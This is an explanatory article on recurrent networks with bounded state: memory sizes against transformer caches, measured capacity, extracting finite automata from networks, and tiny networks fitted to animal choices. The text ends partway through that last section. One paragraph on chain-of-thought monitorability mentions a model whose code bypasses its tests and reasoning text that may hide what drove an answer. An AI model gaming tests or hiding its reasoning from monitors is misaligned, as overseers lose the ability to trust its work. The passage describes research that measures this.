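# Recurrent neural networks with bounded memory: what they can do and how well their reasoning can be read

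## What a bounded memory is and how its size is measured

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. An early item can affect a later output only through this state. In most recurrent networks the state has a fixed size, so a network with 200 units carries 200 numbers whether it has read one word or a million. This keeps the memory and computation needed for each step from growing with the length of the input. It also raises the questions of how large the state is, what the network can and cannot do with a state of that size, and what a person can learn by inspecting it.

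The general form is short:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after that input, and $f$ is the update rule the network learns in training. A second function turns the state into an output.

A network with a single unit is enough to see what this does. Let the inputs be 0s and 1s, and let the update halve the old state, add the new input and round down to the nearest half. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give the states 1, 0.5 and 1 (the last because 0.25 + 1 rounds down to 1). The inputs 0, 0, 1 give 0, 0 and 1. Both sequences end at 1, and nothing that arrives later can separate them again. The state only ever takes four values, so two bits suffice to store it, and those two bits turn out to hold exactly the last two inputs:

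| State | Last two inputs, in order | Next state if 0 arrives | Next state if 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A table like this defines a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol.

The example also shows the basic limit on every bounded memory, which is the number of histories it can distinguish. State size is the number of bits the state can hold, which is the number of stored values times the bits per value. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the same later inputs lead to the same later states, so the network must treat the two histories alike from then on. There are $2^t$ sequences of $t$ binary inputs, so once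 $t$ exceeds $b$, some of them must share a state. This is why no fixed-memory model can copy arbitrary text of unlimited length. The limit does not determine which histories share a state. Another two-bit network could count the 1s, restarting from zero at every fourth, and so keep a running count but lose the order of the inputs.

### The size of a state beside the size of a cache

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, instead save a key and a value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in each attention layer. The model compares later tokens with the key and reads the value when they match. The saved keys and values form the key-value cache, which grows with every token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for key and value.

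To compare the two, take a model that Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, used for experiments on compressing states. It has 1.3 billion parameters, and all 24 of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear recurrence (the new state is a linear function of the old one, so training can run in parallel). Each layer has eight heads, and each head carries a 256 × 256 matrix $S$, which it updates by

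$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer uses the current token to compute a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. $\alpha_t$ scales down the whole matrix. The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the scaled matrix returns for that key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of that difference to write. The model's memory holds 24 × 8 × 256 × 256 = 12,582,912 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up 50.3 megabytes, or 403 million bits, regardless of input length.

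If ordinary attention layers of the same shape replaced the recurrent ones, with 16-bit keys and values, the cache would take 2 × 24 × 8 × 256 × 2 = 196,608 bytes per token. It would be as large as the recurrent state at 256 tokens, about four times as large at 1,000, and 500 times as large at 128,000.

Real models fall on both sides of this imagined pair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and eight key-value heads for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts that model's cache at 16.8 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Kimi-Linear is a hybrid model, which mixes the two kinds of layer. According to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026), it has 20 recurrent layers of 32 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, and seven attention layers that cache a compressed record of 576 numbers per token. The table assumes 32 bits per state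 value, the default in the serving software that Yao, Xu and colleagues tested in *STEPQuant* (2026).

| Model | Fixed state | Cache per token | Cache at 1,000 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3B | 50.3 MB | none | none | none |
| Same shape with attention (hypothetical) | none | 196,608 bytes | 197 MB | 25.2 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 131,072 bytes | 131 MB | 16.8 GB |
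| Kimi-Linear | 41.9 MB | 8,064 bytes | 8.1 MB | 1.03 GB |

A hybrid's memory therefore grows more slowly but is still unbounded. Kimi-Linear's cache becomes larger than its fixed state after about 5,200 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B keeps full attention in just 16 of its 64 layers, but Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) calculate in *Minima-KV* that its cache still reaches 8 gibibytes at 128K tokens. Many recurrent layers also keep a short window of recent inputs beside the matrix. This window is part of the state, though the table leaves it out. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes that in the related Qwen3.5 models, the window's size also does not depend on the length of the text.

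At these sizes the counting limit is very loose. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and 403 million bits could in principle hold any text of up to about 24 million tokens. The trained model falls far short of this. Wan and colleagues report that with its full state it picked the right answer out of four in 70.5% of synthetic retrieval prompts.

### Three places where a state can live

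The recurrence equation doesn't specify what counts as a step. All the examples so far use recurrence across tokens, in which each step is a token and the state passes from one position in the sequence to the next.

In recurrence in depth, a step is a pass through the layers. A model built this way, called a looped transformer, applies the same layers several times to one token before it produces output, and carries a fixed-size vector from one pass to the next. It still uses attention, so its cache still grows with each token, and looping can make the cache larger. For one 24-layer model, *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) calculates a cache size of 576 kibibytes per token if each of six passes keeps its own keys and values, and 192 kibibytes if the six passes share two sets.

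A state can also be written text, as when a model writes notes and starts the next stage of its work from them. The state size is then the number of tokens times the bits per token. 1,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary hold at most 17,000 bits, roughly 24,000 times less than the state of the 1.3-billion-parameter model above. This bound holds only if the model loses access to everything else. A transformer that can still read its cache of the earlier conversation can draw on much more information than the notes hold.

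### What trained networks store in practice

Nominal size is an upper limit on what a memory can hold, and several groups have tried to measure how much of that capacity networks use. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) made the classic measurements in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, distinguishing two stores that are easy to confuse. A network's parameters, the weights set during training, hold what it has learned about its task and stay the same from one input to the next. Its state holds what it has read since the current input began.

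To measure the parameters, Collins and colleagues trained six designs of recurrent network to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs, and let an automatic search choose how many pairs to attempt. A network that gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ labels right has stored

$$n\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

bits, which is $n$ when every answer is right and zero when half of them are. The result was between three and six bits per parameter, about five on average, across network sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. For the state, they presented 64 random numbers and later asked for them back. Every network with fewer than 64 units per layer made errors, and every network with more than 64 reproduced the input almost perfectly. That is one real number per unit, which leaves open how many bits of each number survive.

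Collins and colleagues did not think this second limit mattered much. When their networks predicted Wikipedia text character by character, designs with equal numbers of parameters did equally well even where their numbers of units differed. That conclusion does not hold for tasks that need exact lookup. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, trained small models on associative recall, where the model must return the value that came with a given key earlier in the input. Models with a very small state got worse as the number of key-value pairs grew, and their measured use of the state was close to its maximum. Other models had spare capacity but failed to use it, a training problem that a larger state would not fix.

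Their measure treats a linear layer as one large matrix that maps inputs to outputs. One block of this matrix maps the inputs before step $i$ to the outputs from step $i$ onwards. The rank of that block (the number of independent directions it preserves) is the smallest state size with which any linear recurrence could reproduce the layer's outputs. In layers whose update depends on the input, as in most current designs, the rank is only a lower bound. Even so, rank per stored pair tracked accuracy much better than nominal state size per pair did.

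Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar gap in older, nonlinear networks. They measured how the state at step $t$ responds to a small change in each earlier input, and put the results in a matrix with one row per unit. A network of $d$ units cannot preserve more than $d$ independent input directions, because the matrix has only $d$ rows. The number that matters in practice can be far lower. They measured it with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. In untrained networks of 200 units run for 100 steps, the stable rank levelled off well below 200. This happened even when the design kept the influence of early inputs from fading, because the influences of different inputs converged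 on the same few directions.

Their remedy was an update rule that moves each block of the state down one place at every step and writes the new input at the top, much as the two-bit example does. The resulting network solved two standard memory tasks on which a plain network and an orthogonal network of the same size failed. The comparison shows that the update rule matters as well as the size, but it rests on three runs of small synthetic tasks. The new network also needs a larger state for longer sequences. Stable rank also misses some memories. A unit that has settled at 1 can preserve a yes-or-no fact about an early input even though a small change to that input would no longer change the unit's value.

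The number of bits per value is an equally uncertain guide to memory size. Yao and colleagues rounded the state of Qwen3.8-27B, another hybrid, after every step. The model averaged 80.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks with 32-bit values, 71.9% with plain rounding to 8 bits, and 12.7% with 4 bits. Rounding errors feed back into the next update and build up most in the heads that hold information longest. When the researchers gave those heads more bits and scaled rows and columns separately, the model reached 80.6% again with 6.4 bits per value, so it needs at most about a fifth of its nominal bits. By contrast, Wan and colleagues found that their 256 × 256 matrices were harder to shrink than they appeared. Most of each matrix's energy lay in far fewer than 256 directions, but cutting the state to a quarter of its size without retraining lowered retrieval accuracy from 70.5% to 60.4%, because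 the model needed some of the information in the low-energy directions.

### Four levels of evidence that someone has understood a state

We can know the size of a state without knowing what it contains. Claims about its contents rest on evidence that varies considerably in strength, and the two-bit network can illustrate each level of evidence.

The weakest level is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal values. A probe with a single threshold can identify the latest input, since the state is 1 or more exactly when that input was 1. It can't reliably identify the input before that, because the answer alternates along the scale (no, yes, no, yes), but a more flexible probe would. A probe may therefore miss a fact that is present in the state. Even when a probe finds a fact, the network may not use it.

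Predicting behaviour is a stronger test. An explanation passes if the researcher can use it to predict correctly, from the state, what the network will do next on inputs that were not used to form the explanation. A wrong explanation can still pass if two facts always occur together and it picks the one that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

Researchers break such ties with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal value and check whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If the table above is right, overwriting a state of 1 with 0.5 should make the network behave as though its last two inputs had been 1, 0 instead of 0, 1. An intervention can succeed on one fact and leave the rest of the state unexplained, and a careless one pushes the network into a condition that never arises in normal use.

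At the strongest level, a simpler machine replaces the network. The four-row table does everything the two-bit network does, and anyone can check all eight of its transitions. For larger networks, people usually check only a sample of inputs, so the replacement may still differ from the network on an unusual input. The replacement also has to be small enough to follow. Any network with a bounded state is a finite automaton when it runs on a digital computer, but a table with up to $2^{403{,}000{,}000}$ rows would be too large for anyone to understand.

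### Reading a state made of words

Written reasoning, unlike the other memories, can be read without a probe. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer, and its monitorability is how well an observer can detect properties of the model's behaviour by reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in its subtitle. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer needed. It treats faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning that actually took place, as a separate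 matter. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible observer who reads the chain of thought with the best possible observer who sees only the prompt. If both can predict equally well whether, say, the model's code will bypass its tests, the text adds no information about that. Opaque serial depth measures how much computation can happen between one written word and the next. A fluent chain of thought, like a successful probe, may therefore not show what the model used to reach its answer. One can check by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

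## Recurrent networks converted into finite-state machines

Replacing a network with a table of its states is the strongest evidence that someone has understood it, but most such tables are too long to read. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the search for short tables to around 1990, when researchers noticed that recurrent networks and finite automata both read one symbol at a time and move from state to state. A short table exists only if the many hidden vectors a network passes through fall into a few groups whose members behave alike.

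### From hidden values to a table

Parity is the simplest task that shows how this works. The network reads 0s and 1s and must output 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. Two units are enough:

$$a_t = \max(0,\; a_{t-1}+b_{t-1}-x_t), \qquad b_t = \max(0,\; x_t-a_{t-1}-b_{t-1})$$

The output is $a_t + b_t$, and the network starts at (0, 0). To extract an automaton, we try both inputs from the starting vector, then both inputs from each new vector, and stop when no new vector appears. This gives three states:

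| Hidden vector (a, b) | Output | Next vector if 0 arrives | Next vector if 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The table has one more row than it needs. To minimise it, we group the states by output and split a group only if some input sends its members to different groups. The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) both output 1. A 0 sends both to a state that outputs 1, and a 1 sends both to (0, 0), so they can share a row. Two states remain, "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. The merged row no longer shows whether the latest input was a 1, which gives (0, 1), or a 0, which gives (1, 0). The network stored this distinction, although its output never depends on it.

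In a trained network the vectors rarely match exactly, so the researcher treats any two within a small distance as the same state. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) used this method in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* to follow a 100-unit network as it learned parity from all sequences of up to ten symbols. At first the extracted automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network then solved sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The final automaton still had redundant states, but minimisation reduced it to the same two as above. Distinguishing two states takes only one bit, while the network's 100 units hold 3,200 bits at 32 bits per unit.

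Van Rossem and Saxe also derived a rough condition for two histories to merge. The correct outputs must agree after every possible continuation, and

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, $m$ is the length of the shorter history, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the design. $G$ is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. So long histories merge more easily than short ones, and too little data or large initial weights can prevent merging altogether. In the experiments, networks on the wrong side of this boundary fitted their training data perfectly and did no better than chance on sequences of length 100.

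### Three-valued codes inserted into the network

A network that plays a video game is harder to convert. Its inputs are images, which almost never repeat exactly, and nothing guarantees that its hidden vectors will gather into tight groups. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, handled both problems by forcing the signals inside a trained network through a discrete code. Their target was a Moore machine, a finite automaton that attaches an output to each state (here, the action to take in the game). The procedure has six steps:

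1. Run the trained network and record two vectors at every time step: the features it computes from the current image, and its hidden state. For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues mixed in random actions so that the recordings would cover more situations.
2. Train an autoencoder on each set of vectors. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a vector into a code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from the code. In a quantized bottleneck network, each unit of the code must be −1, 0 or +1.
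3. Insert the two autoencoders into the original network, one where the image features enter the recurrent layer and the other where the hidden state passes to the next time step. Everything the network carries forward must now fit into the code.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the combined network to reproduce the action probabilities of the original.
5. Run it again and list every code that occurs. Each distinct hidden code is a state and each distinct image code is an input symbol. The recorded transitions fill in the table.
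6. Minimise the table by merging states that behave identically, then merging input symbols that always have the same effect.

The second step needs care because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get a gradient of zero through it. Koul and colleagues rounded on the forward pass and ignored the rounding when they computed gradients. They also gave the code units the activation $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which is flat around zero, so a unit can settle at 0 as well as at the two extremes.

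They first tried tasks for which they already knew the correct machine. In Mode Counter, the player must name the hidden mode of an environment at each step. The "Amnesia" version requires only the current observation, "Blind" requires only a count of elapsed steps, and "Tracker" requires both. The Tomita grammars are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s, and have been a standard test of extraction for decades. The ranges below cover different code sizes.

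| Task | Original network | States before minimising | States after | Accuracy of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 100% | 6–7 | 4 | 100% |
| Blind | 100% | 12–13 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker, smallest codes | 100% | 58 | 50 | 98% |
| Tracker, other sizes | 100% | 23–91 | 10 | 100% |
| Tomita 1–4 and 7 | 100% | 13–107 | 2–5 | 100% |
| Tomita 5, 8-unit code | 100% | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| Tomita 5, 16-unit code | 100% | 316 | 4 | 100% |
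| Tomita 6 | 99% | 100–518 | 11–12 | 98–99% |

(The table omits one published figure for Blind, 5 states before minimising and 10 after, which must be a misprint because minimising cannot add states.)

Small errors added many states to the machines. Tracker needs 10 states, but the machine with 98% accuracy had 50. Tomita 6 needs 3, and the slightly faulty machines had 11 or 12. Minimisation preserves all of a machine's behaviour, including its mistakes, and irregular mistakes require extra states. A machine with few states is therefore some evidence that the network learned the rule cleanly, but one with many may come from a network that nearly learned it.

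For the Atari games, nobody knew the correct finite-state machine in advance. Each network had 32 recurrent units, or 1,024 bits of state at 32 bits per unit, and Koul and colleagues tried hidden codes of 64 and 128 units. A 64-unit code has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and the Pong network used fewer than 400 of them.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Input symbols after |
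|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Minimising did not change any score. In four games the machine matched the network or came very close, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it scored considerably lower. Koul and colleagues traced the lower scores to rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the machine never did.

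### What the Pong machine explains

Some of the tables seemed easy to interpret. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one input symbol, so they cannot respond to the screen. The Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop. In the Pong machine, each input symbol leads to the same state regardless of the current state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong network uses no memory and reacts only to what is on the screen.

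Koul and Fern also worked on a follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), which makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers started from the table before minimisation, because minimising had merged moments of the game that looked quite different to a person. They collapsed long unbranching sequences into single arrows and looked for decision points, the states where the next step depends on the screen. Their Pong machine had one important decision point, at the start of each round, which led to one of three loops of play. Which loop followed depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they removed all but one of the loops, the machine still scored 21.

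So one machine can play perfect Pong from the screen alone, and another can do it without using the screen. This is possible because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same images. The screen and the number of elapsed steps can therefore largely be predicted from each other, and we can't tell from the score which one a network relies on. In all seven Atari games they studied, Danesh and colleagues could likewise prune every decision point without lowering the score. They pruned the extracted machine, so the test shows that these choices were unnecessary for playing well, even though the original network still made them.

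The longer tables were more informative where the screen or sensor readings mattered. For CartPole, in which the player balances a pole on a cart, pruning left four states. The machine pushed left until the pole's velocity crossed a threshold, then pushed right. It kept the maximum score of 500.

### Building the table from queries

A different approach starts from the network's answers and uses its hidden values only as a check. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton by asking questions about it. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether the automaton accepts that beginning followed by that ending, and L* assigns beginnings with identical rows to the same state. For parity, "1" and "10" have identical rows because adding the same ending to each always gives the same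 answer, so L* arrives at two states without producing the redundant third state.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the unknown machine. Filling in a cell is easy because it only requires running the string through the network. L* also requires a check that its current automaton is right on every string, and no practical procedure can do that for a neural network. Weiss and colleagues instead compared the L* automaton with a second, rough automaton, built by dividing up the network's hidden space, which starts as one undivided region. They explored the two side by side until they found a string that the automata classified differently, then ran it through the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, L* used the string as a counterexample and extended its grid; if the rough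 automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions.

Every counterexample found this way is a real error, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. The method was fast and accurate on small problems. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks, with hidden sizes of up to 500, on randomly generated automata, and recovered the exact automaton behind the training data from 36 of them. An older method that splits the range of every hidden dimension in half often gave more than 60,000 states on the same kind of network and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

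The method was also good at finding mistakes in networks. One network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. However, the method could not summarise this network. After three minutes, it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy was close to chance. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) later applied the same approach to transformers, which is possible because L* needs only answers to its queries.

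### Training a network to use a fixed list of states

One can also build the discrete states in from the start. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave each network $k$ learnable vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$, called centroids. At each step the network computes an ordinary update $u_t$, compares it with every centroid, and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

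$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(u_t\cdot s_j/\tau)}, \qquad h_t=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\, s_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest centroid. As $\tau$ approaches zero, one weight approaches 1 and the network becomes a finite automaton with at most $k$ states. Wang and Niepert trained at $\tau = 1$ and found that the weights were already sharp enough on simple grammars. They built the transition table by counting the transitions between centroids on each input and keeping the most frequent ones.

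The networks had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the smallest correct automaton has states, and the extracted tables were correct for Tomita grammars 1–4 and 7. The experiment left out grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary network failed to learn them within an hour. Both are simple cases of state tracking that depend on counts that wrap around, as parity does. The main practical drawback of this approach is that it requires training a new network, so it cannot explain an existing one.

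### Brackets and other tasks with no finite table

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Checking this requires keeping track of how many brackets are open, and no finite-state machine can do that for every depth. A machine that is correct up to depth $d$ needs $d + 2$ states: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and one for strings that have already failed. When Weiss and colleagues ran L* on networks trained on brackets up to depth 11, each counterexample typically extended the extracted machine by one level, and the machine reached depth 8 before L* stalled. For one network, the next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

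A person would describe the same behaviour with a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. Recurrent networks can learn to count this way, and *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that generalise beyond what any finite automaton can do. A real network has limited precision, so its counter eventually fails and a complete table exists, but the table is a much longer description than the rule.

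Wang and Niepert's bracket networks are LSTMs, which carry a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. The centroids restrict only the hidden state, so the cell state can hold the count of open brackets. After training on depths up to 5, an ordinary LSTM misclassified 33.4% of strings with depths from 10 to 20 and up to 100 symbols. An LSTM with centroids and "peephole" connections, which let its gates read the cell state, misclassified 0.1%. On strings of depth 20 and up to 1,000 symbols, the error rates were 54.3% and 2.0%. Centroids without peepholes helped little. Wang and Niepert did not test peepholes without centroids on brackets, so their results do not show how much each contributed. With only 1,008 training strings, the best design's error at depth 20 rose to 38%.

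The hidden state of the successful network used mainly two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject", while a single cell-state unit tracked the depth. A table of the centroids would therefore be easy to read but would omit the depth, which the network relies on to do the task. The same caution applies to the paper's film-review classifier, where words such as "loved" led to one centroid and words such as "worst" to another, because the classifier can also store information in its cell state.

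Palindromes are harder because a counter is not enough. To check that the second half of a string mirrors the first, the machine must store the first half exactly. With 26 letters, a first half of ten letters requires 26¹⁰ states, about 141 trillion. Wang and Niepert's best network made errors on 29.8% of palindrome tests with up to 500 letters, compared with 47.7% for the ordinary LSTM.

### Whether the machine belongs to the network

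Any procedure that groups hidden vectors will produce some finite machine, whether or not the network works like one. Kolen raised this objection in *Fool's Gold* at a 1993 conference. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead treats vectors as the same state if they are close together, and in some networks close vectors soon behave differently.

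Kolen's example was a network of three units with no input, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started 1,000 copies within 0.01 of a common point. After 17 steps some copies output A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region the network can reach. A finite-state machine that groups the starting points into one state will therefore eventually need two different next states for the same input. Dividing the space into smaller regions delays this but doesn't prevent it.

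He also argued that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine appears. Suppose someone watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes l if it is on the left or r if it is on the right. The letters form runs whose lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of all speeds make up a language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a more complex class, although the wheels have not changed.

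Kolen accepted extraction in one case, when an engineer wants a finite-state machine and will discard the network afterwards, so how the network worked doesn't matter. Koul and colleagues' machines fit this case, since they play the games themselves and we can judge them by their scores. But this doesn't establish that a machine explains the original network. The Breakout machine scored about half as much as its network, and the pruned Pong machine shows that even equal scores can come from different behaviour.

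The objection has a better reply for simple grammars. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly models a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to correspond to that automaton. The proof doesn't cover networks like Kolen's, where tiny differences grow, because they aren't robust. In Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged during training, and the states in every merged pair agreed on all future outputs, as Casey's result predicts. L* also avoids part of the objection, because it separates two histories when some ending produces different answers. This is Kolen's own criterion, applied to a finite number of endings. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a network trained on Atari or on text.

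### How far extraction has scaled

Recent work has mostly broadened the kinds of input and output that extraction can handle. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata that can read symbols from very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of decimal numbers, though their first comparison with earlier methods still uses the Tomita grammars. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters hidden states to build machines that write an output string as they read. When a cluster has several possible next states for one symbol, the symptom Kolen described, the method splits the cluster.

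*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains recurrent networks to make decisions when the agent sees only part of the situation. It then extracts small finite-state controllers that match the networks' choices on recorded runs as closely as possible, so that formal methods can check the controllers against a model of the problem. The results apply to a network only as far as its choices agree with its controller's.

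These methods are still far from working on language models. The largest networks that Weiss and colleagues converted carried at most 1,000 numbers from step to step, while the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model carries 12.6 million. Danesh and colleagues also had difficulty with Lunar Lander, a small control task with random starting conditions. After pruning, their machine still had more than 1,300 states and at least 184 decision points, and they could not describe it concisely. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different runs of the same network passed through mostly different states. They suggested that their discretisation might be the cause, or that the networks had memorised many separate sequences of play and matched each new situation to the nearest one. If the networks had memorised their play, a better extraction method would still produce a long table.

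## Networks of one to four units fitted to animal choices

Researchers can keep a network so small that its state is only one or two numbers, then look at how each input changes that state, instead of extracting a table from the finished network. Neuroscientists train such networks to predict an individual animal's next choice, then treat the trained network as a hypothesis about how that animal learns.

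*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits networks of one to four units to eight datasets from six tasks. The simplest task is reversal learning, in which a monkey chooses between two options. One option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap at an unannounced point in each block of 80 trials. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other, and the chance of a reward depends on the second stage. A third version also swaps which second stage each option usually leads to. The human tasks have more options, more stages or rewards of varying size.

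| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units that predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 1–2 |
| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 67,009 in total | 1–2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 1–2 |
| Two-stage | 10 mice | 133,974 in total | 1–2 |
| Two-stage with swapped transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 1–4 |
| Three-option reversal learning | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 |
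| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 |

The animal rows give the range across most individuals. On average across animals, two-unit networks did best for the monkeys and four-unit networks did best for the 17 mice.

### Fitting a network to one animal

Each animal has its own network. Before every trial, the network receives the animal's previous choice, the second stage it led to and whether a reward followed, and outputs a probability for each option. The hidden units are gated recurrent units, which update the state by

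$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,n_t + z_t\,h_{t-1}$$

The network computes a candidate value $n_t$ from the last trial and the old state. It also computes a number $z_t$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the animal's choices. Ji-An and colleagues divided each animal's trials into ten parts. They trained the network on eight, used the ninth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and scored the network on the tenth. They then repeated the process, rotating the parts' roles.

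A one-unit network carries only one 32-bit value from trial to trial, but its update rule is considerably larger. The one-unit networks for animals have a separate set of nine weights and biases for each kind of trial, and networks with one or two units have roughly 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. So when Ji-An and colleagues compare a network with a classical model of the same dimension, both carry the same number of values forward, but the network's update rule is much more flexible.

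The classical models come from three families. Model-free reinforcement learning keeps a value for each option and moves it towards the rewards received. Model-based reinforcement learning keeps values for the second stages and calculates each option's value from where that option tends to lead. Bayesian inference keeps the probability that a given option is currently the better one. None of the more than 30 such models predicted animals' choices as well as a network that tracked the same number of quantities. Larger networks did not do significantly better than the best tiny ones, and some did worse because there was too little data to train them. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements over classical models were small.

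The extra parameters could have let the networks fit noise, so the researchers also fitted networks to the choices of simulated reinforcement-learning and Bayesian agents. The best network was as accurate as the model that had generated the choices and needed the same number of dimensions. The networks needed more data than the classical models, and overtook them only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. People completed at most 200 trials each, so the researchers first trained a 20-unit "teacher" network on all subjects, then trained a small network for each person to match the teacher's probabilities. For one mouse, this method reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

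### Reading a one-unit network from a plot

With a single unit and two options, one number describes the network's whole state:

$$L = \log\frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})}$$

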